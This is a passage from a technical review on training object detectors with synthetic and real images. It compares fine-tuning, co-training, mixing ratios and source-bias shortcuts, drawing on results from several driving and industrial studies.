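Tremblay and colleagues used varied backgrounds and rendered distractors, which make this shortcut less useful, and they think the variety itself taught the backbone something worthwhile. Ljungqvist and colleagues used game images in which the renderer drew the whole frame, so rendering artifacts did not distinguish objects from the background in the same way. They also suspect that training hardly changed their backbone, whose layers had an average CKA similarity of 0.83 to 0.85 with those of the frozen one.

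Unfreezing the backbone later in training is risky. Lepetit and colleagues trained with a frozen Inception-ResNet for 1.2 million steps and then unfroze it. The score fell from 72.5 to 70.9 on the PointGrey camera and from 61.7 to 6.1 on the Asus camera. Keeping the backbone frozen is safer when a developer pastes rendered objects into photographs from a single camera. With fully rendered or highly varied images, freezing may not help, or may lower the score by several points.

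The choice of photographs for pretraining matters too. Tremblay and colleagues also started from COCO weights, which come from a detector already trained on labelled cars. This detector scored 56.1 on KITTI without further training and 83.7 after training on their randomized images, compared with 78.1 when they started from ImageNet weights.

### Fine-tuning against co-training

After training Faster R-CNN on randomized images, Tremblay and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on real KITTI images at a tenth of the original learning rate. With all 6,000 real images, the detector reached 98.5 AP for easy cars at an overlap of 0.5, which is 2.1 points more than with real images alone and 1.6 points more than with pretraining on Virtual KITTI instead of the randomized images.

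The real images alone gave about 96.4, so fine-tuning removed more than half of the remaining shortfall. But the team again used the test images to decide when to stop training, which may account for part of the gain. The test also covers only large, visible cars, so it doesn't show whether the synthetic images help with small or half-hidden ones.

Nowruzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2019) compared fine-tuning with co-training for detecting cars and people in *How much real data do we actually need*. They trained a small detector, SSD with a MobileNet backbone, from scratch. They paired three synthetic sources (Synscapes, the 2017 Grand Theft Auto V images and CARLA) with three real ones (BDD100K, nuScenes and a blend of KITTI and Cityscapes). The table shows their results for BDD100K and the game images. Recall is the share of real objects found, and precision and recall are averaged over many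 overlap and confidence thresholds.

| Training data | People, precision | People, recall | Cars, precision | Cars, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All real images | 0.279 | 0.087 | 0.619 | 0.422 |
| 10% of the real images | 0.253 | 0.041 | 0.557 | 0.341 |
| The same 10%, co-trained with game images | 0.284 | 0.089 | 0.612 | 0.337 |
| Game images, then fine-tuned on 10% | 0.298 | 0.114 | 0.594 | 0.404 |

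With a tenth of the real images, fine-tuning gave higher recall than co-training for both people and cars in all nine pairings, but lower precision for people in eight of them. Nowruzi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is better, which holds if missed objects matter most. However, their recall average includes confidence thresholds up to 0.95, so a detector that finds the same objects with less confidence gets a lower average. Part of fine-tuning's advantage in recall may therefore come from higher confidence rather than from finding more objects.

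Burdorf, Plum and Hasenklever (2022), in *Reducing the Amount of Real World Data for Object Detector Training*, repeated the comparison with a YOLOv3 pretrained on COCO, using 2,727 images from Cityscapes and 25,000 from Synscapes. They trained the model five times for each training setup. The scores are AP at an overlap of 0.5, with the standard deviation over the runs.

| Class | Synthetic first, then real | Both together |
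|---|---|---|
| Cars | 63.6 ± 0.7 | 63.5 ± 0.6 |
| People | 35.2 ± 1.3 | 37.8 ± 0.6 |
| All classes | 37.1 ± 0.8 | 38.4 ± 1.3 |

Burdorf and colleagues report no significant difference. That is clearly true for cars, but for people, co-training led by 2.6 points, about four times the standard error, so the lead is probably real.

On industrial metal parts, Vanherle and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked better than mixing. They kept the total at 3,510 images, varied the share of real ones and reached 83.7 AP with equal numbers of real and synthetic images. The four studies differ in detector, starting weights and learning rates, so they don't establish which method is better in general. A developer can try both methods with the same images, since neither needs extra labels.

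### How many real images a synthetic set can replace

Burdorf and colleagues also estimated how many real images synthetic ones can replace. Detection error usually falls along a power law as the training set grows:

1 − mAP = 10^β · N^γ

N is the number of training images, and β and γ are constants fitted to the measurements. Because γ is negative, the error shrinks as N grows. The team fitted one curve for each share of real images and used it to estimate how many images a mixed set needs to match a detector trained on all 2,727 real ones. The table gives the number of real images in that mixed set.

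| Share of real images | All classes | Cars | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 908 | 1,744 | 538 |
| 10% | 778 | 1,844 | 778 |
| 20% | 1,137 | 2,337 | 1,122 |
| 50% | 1,214 | 2,337 | 1,607 |

In the best case for all classes, synthetic data reduced the number of real images needed from 2,727 to 778, or by about 70%. The reduction was much smaller for cars, which are already common in Cityscapes. At a 10% share, replacing each real image took about 4 synthetic images for people and 19 for cars.

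Some of these numbers are extrapolations. For cars at a 5% share, the matching set has 34,887 images, more than Synscapes and Cityscapes combined. The team also redrew the Synscapes scenes with a learned renderer and found similar savings. But that renderer was trained on labelled Cityscapes photographs, so its images did not really replace real data.

Nowruzi and colleagues measured how detection worsens with fewer real images. On BDD100K, recall for cars fell from 0.422 with the full set to 0.341 with 10% of it and 0.285 with 2.5%. Training on Synscapes and then fine-tuning on the 2.5% gave 0.335, about the same as training on 10% of the real images alone.

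*The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for warehouse pallets. It reports that detectors trained on up to 500 synthetic images and no real ones did at best slightly better than one trained on 16 real images. Adding synthetic images to those 16 gave the most notable gain.

### When more synthetic data makes a detector worse

*Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* (Zhu, Lin and Wu, 2026) shows that the gains are not guaranteed. Zhu, Lin and Wu added 0, 2,100 or 4,200 synthetic images from Unreal Engine 5.7 to 4,200 real dashboard images. They trained 13 detectors on each of the three resulting sets, starting from COCO weights, and measured mAP@0.5 on 517 other real images with 14 classes, including electric tricycles and roadside stalls.

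| Detector | Real only | With 2,100 synthetic | With 4,200 synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.733 | 0.758 | 0.707 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.714 | 0.736 | 0.699 |
| YOLO26m | 0.707 | 0.708 | 0.710 |
| YOLOv5mu | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.704 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.736 | 0.692 | 0.691 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.669 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of synthetic data improves detection. Their best detector, YOLO11m, did improve, but only five of the 13 detectors improved with the smaller addition, and the average fell slightly. With the larger addition, 12 of the 13 got worse. The researchers trained the real-only detectors on a laptop and the others on a server, possibly with different batch sizes, and report no repeated runs.

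They blame the domain gap, but their labels are another possible explanation. Their program drew a box around each connected patch of one class in the engine's segmentation image, so two overlapping tricycles get one box and a car behind a pole may get two. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues avoided this problem in their game data by using depth to separate cars. Adding synthetic images would also add wrong boxes, however good the rendering.

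Özeren and Bhowmick (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Tasks*, found that adding synthetic data had opposite effects for cameras and lidar. They trained YOLOv7 on 6,000 KITTI images plus 0, 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 synthetic ones, and the score on KITTI test images rose with each addition. Adding 6,000 synthetic images to 6,000 from BDD100K also improved scores on both datasets. Training on synthetic images alone gave poor results on KITTI, but slightly better results on BDD100K than training on KITTI images alone.

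For lidar, Özeren and Bhowmick trained the detector SECOND on 4,000 real scans from KITTI or from A2D2, another German driving dataset. Adding 2,000 or 4,000 synthetic scans to KITTI lowered the score on KITTI, and adding 4,000 to A2D2 lowered it on A2D2. The mixture of A2D2 and synthetic scans did score higher than A2D2 alone when the test scans came from KITTI. In their conclusion, they write that the lidar results follow the same trend as the camera results, but their experiments contradict this.

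They started every network from random weights to isolate the effect of the data. This probably makes synthetic data look more useful than it would be to a developer with a pretrained backbone. Both researchers work for the company that made the synthetic data. The lidar result also differs from that of Marcus and colleagues, whose detectors, after fine-tuning on real scans, did about as well as one trained on KITTI alone.

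### The mixing threshold

In the two-cue example, a sharp border predicts the correct label 99% of the time in rendered images and 50% of the time in real ones, while shape is correct 90% of the time in both. Randomizing the border in about 18% of the regions was enough to make an ideal classifier follow shape. Replacing the same share of the rendered images with real ones has the same effect, provided the network can't tell which ones are real. With 10% real images, the border is correct 94.1% of the time and its weight is ln(0.941/0.059) ≈ 2.77. This is higher than shape's weight of 2.20, so the classifier still follows the border and its accuracy on real roads is 50%. With 20% real images, the border's weight falls to 2.11, so the classifier always follows shape and its accuracy on real roads rises to 90%.

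The threshold depends heavily on the strength of the artifact. If the border predicted correctly in only 92% of rendered images, the threshold would be (0.92 − 0.9)/(0.92 − 0.5), or about 5%.

It also falls if the border never appears in real images at all. A region without a sharp border is then either a real region or, most likely, rendered background. If ρ is the share of real images, the odds that such a region is a car, before the classifier looks at shape, are

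(0.01 · (1 − ρ) + ρ) to (0.99 · (1 − ρ) + ρ)

A car-like shape multiplies the odds of a car by 9, so it outweighs a missing border once the odds of a car given no border are better than 1 to 9. This happens when about 10% of the images are real. The classifier still uses the border in rendered images, where it is reliable, and uses shape in real ones.

A network that can tell rendered images from real ones by other marks, such as sensor noise, can still label the rendered ones by their borders, whatever the share of real images. If it has learned from enough real images, it gets 99% on rendered regions and 90% on real ones. But this wastes much of the synthetic data. The network gains little from learning shape on images it can already label by their borders, so it must learn nearly everything about shape from the few real images.

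The effect of real images depends on how often the network sees them, not on how many the developer has. For this reason, *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025), a study of a robot that pushes objects, treats the mixing ratio as a sampling weight. In a set of 1,000 real and 9,000 rendered images, 10% are real. If the program draws a quarter of every batch from the real images, each one appears three times as often as each rendered image, and the real share passes the 18% threshold. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) also argues for using both sources while giving more weight to real examples. Neither study involved detectors, and repeating a small real set too often can lead the network to memorize it.

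The detection results don't show a sudden jump at any share of real images. Nowruzi and colleagues found gains with real shares of 2.5% to 10%, which would be too small to stop a network from relying on a border cue that is right 99% of the time. Either the shortcuts in their data were weaker, or the network could distinguish real images from synthetic ones, or the gains came from something else. In the rural study, half of the images were real even with the larger synthetic set, but the extra synthetic images still did harm. A shortcut of the simple two-cue kind is therefore an unlikely cause.

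### When the source predicts the class

Training on real and synthetic images together can also create a shortcut that neither dataset has on its own. Developers often add synthetic images to get more examples of a rare class, so a rendered look then predicts that class.

Suppose a real dataset contains 9,900 cars and 100 cyclists, and the developer adds 1,900 rendered cyclists and 100 rendered cars. The detector is then shown a real cyclist. The object's shape indicates a cyclist, and shape is right 90% of the time, so it multiplies the odds that the object is a cyclist by 9.

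If the network can't distinguish rendered images from real ones, all 2,000 cyclists and 10,000 cars in the training set count, and the odds are 9 · 2,000 to 10,000, or 1.8 to 1 in favour of a cyclist. If it can, only the real examples count, so the odds are 9 · 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 11, and it classifies the cyclist as a car, as it would have without the rendered images. It also gives a rendered car whose shape points to "car" odds of about 2 to 1 of being a cyclist, because nearly every rendered object in training was a cyclist.

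*From Fake to Real* proves that a developer can't remove this kind of bias by adding synthetic images to a skewed dataset. Its theorem concerns a class Y, such as landbird or waterbird, a misleading attribute B, such as a land or water background, and the source G. It assumes that one background is more common than another for one class, and that the order is reversed for a second class. Then every version of the dataset that adds synthetic images has

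P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y)

so background and source together still say something about the class. A short argument shows why. Added images don't change the real ones, so among the real images the background still predicts the class. Only changing the real part itself could remove that link.

For example, if most real landbirds stand on land and most real waterbirds on water, a developer may generate landbirds on water and waterbirds on land until the numbers balance. The background then doesn't predict the class across the whole set. But water almost always appears with landbirds in the generated images and with waterbirds in the real ones, so a network that can recognize generated images can still use the background to predict the class.

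The theorem describes the data and doesn't prove that a network will use the bias, so the researchers tested this with experiments. They trained a ResNet-50 to classify whole images, adding images generated by Stable Diffusion to the training data. One dataset has four classes (big dogs, small dogs, landbirds and waterbirds), and the background matches the class in at least 95% of the training images. The table gives accuracy on real images, averaged over several strengths of the bias. The worst group is the combination of class and background on which the network was least accurate.

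| Training | Worst group | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6% | 68.1% |
| Generated images only, balanced | 51.2% | 77.0% |
| Real images plus a balanced generated set | 48.9% | 76.8% |
| Generated images added until all groups are equal | 59.5% | 75.6% |
| Real first, then generated | 59.6% | 82.8% |
| Generated first, then real | 72.6% | 83.4% |

Training on balanced generated images first and real images second worked best. All the images in each stage have the same source, so the source can't predict the class. Mixing generated and real images was still much better than using real images alone, so the bias reduced the benefit of the generated images but didn't eliminate it.

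The order matters because the last stage adapts the network to real photographs. That stage can also bring back the bias of the real data, so the researchers recommend combining it with methods that give more weight to neglected groups. The generated images in the first stage must also be balanced. On a dataset of faces, worst-group accuracy was 82.3% with balanced pretraining and 69.6% when the generated images copied the skew of the real ones.

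All of this evidence comes from image classification. Generated images are also made differently from rendered streets, and the images used in detection contain many objects of several classes. Training in two stages also doesn't prevent the original kind of shortcut. If rendered cars have sharp borders, the network can still learn to rely on them in the first stage, and training on real images has to correct that in the second.

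### The evidence from driving

No driving study has directly measured whether a detector uses an image's source, real or synthetic, to predict an object's class. Burdorf and colleagues' experiment comes closest, because Synscapes has many people while Cityscapes has mostly cars. Nowruzi and colleagues counted 0.31 cars per person in Synscapes and 4.09 in their blend of KITTI and Cityscapes, so the odds of a car rather than a person differ about 13-fold between the two sources.

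If the detector had relied on that, training in two stages should have helped with people. But co-training scored higher on people, and the class that was rare in the real images gained most from the synthetic ones. This counts against a strong source bias in that mixture, but the study didn't test for such a bias, and 13-fold is mild compared with the cyclist example.

In the experiments of Nowruzi and colleagues, fine-tuned detectors found more people than co-trained ones did, but they also found more cars, which were common in the real images. A general benefit of fine-tuning explains this pattern equally well, so the result for people is not clear evidence for the opposite conclusion.

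The risk should be greatest where nearly all examples of a class are synthetic. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) notes that many researchers add synthetic images for rare traffic signs. *SynthDrive* (2025) added tens of thousands of synthetic warning tripods and folding signs to a driving dataset, and average precision on the rare classes rose by 3.5%. In *LTDA-Drive*, Yurt, Ye and colleagues (2025) replace common objects in KITTI scenes with generated pedestrians and cyclists. They report a 34.75% improvement on rare classes over competing methods. Every generated object in their edited images belongs to a rare class, so a network could learn to associate generation artifacts with those classes. Regenerating some of the cars as well would weaken that link.

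The most extreme case is the detection of trucks carrying trees. In *M4World* (2026), a detector trained on 50,000 real clips found 1.0% of these trucks. After the researchers added 500 clips from a video generator to the training data, it found 69.7%, and its score on ordinary traffic stayed the same. This result is reassuring only if the test trucks came from real recordings, because a detector that relied on the generator's artifacts would do just as well on generated clips.

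Developers can easily check for source bias by comparing how often the trained detector mistakes rendered cars for cyclists with how often it does so for real cars of similar size and pose. If the rate is much higher for rendered cars, the detector has linked the rendered look to the rare class. Adding rendered cars and cyclists in the same proportion as in the real data would break this link but leave cyclists as rare as before. A compromise is to add many rendered cyclists and train in two stages.

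### Why a few real images help so much

Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that a few real images help so much because they correct shortcuts. They call this "a possible explanation", and their conclusion leaves open whether real images instead make up for inaccurate models of the sensor and scene, or for a mismatch in how the target objects look.

A little real data can also fix problems unrelated to shortcuts. In lidar experiments, Marcus and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few hundred real scans recovered nearly all the performance lost by training on oversized boxes. Some of the gain that other studies attribute to closing the gap in appearance between synthetic and real data may likewise come from learning how tightly human labellers draw boxes.

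Ljungqvist and colleagues' frozen-backbone result fits the shortcut explanation somewhat better. The head alone produced the whole gap, so a small number of real images could plausibly close it. But a head can also learn the wrong box sizes or class mix from game images, so this result doesn't distinguish between the explanations either.

A controlled experiment could test whether real data helps mainly by correcting shortcuts. A developer would train one detector on scenes where only cars have sharp borders and another on the same scenes with sharp borders on other objects too, then fine-tune both on the same few hundred real images. If so, the first detector should gain much more than the second. If both gain about equally, they are mostly learning something else from the real images, such as what real camera images look like or how people draw boxes.
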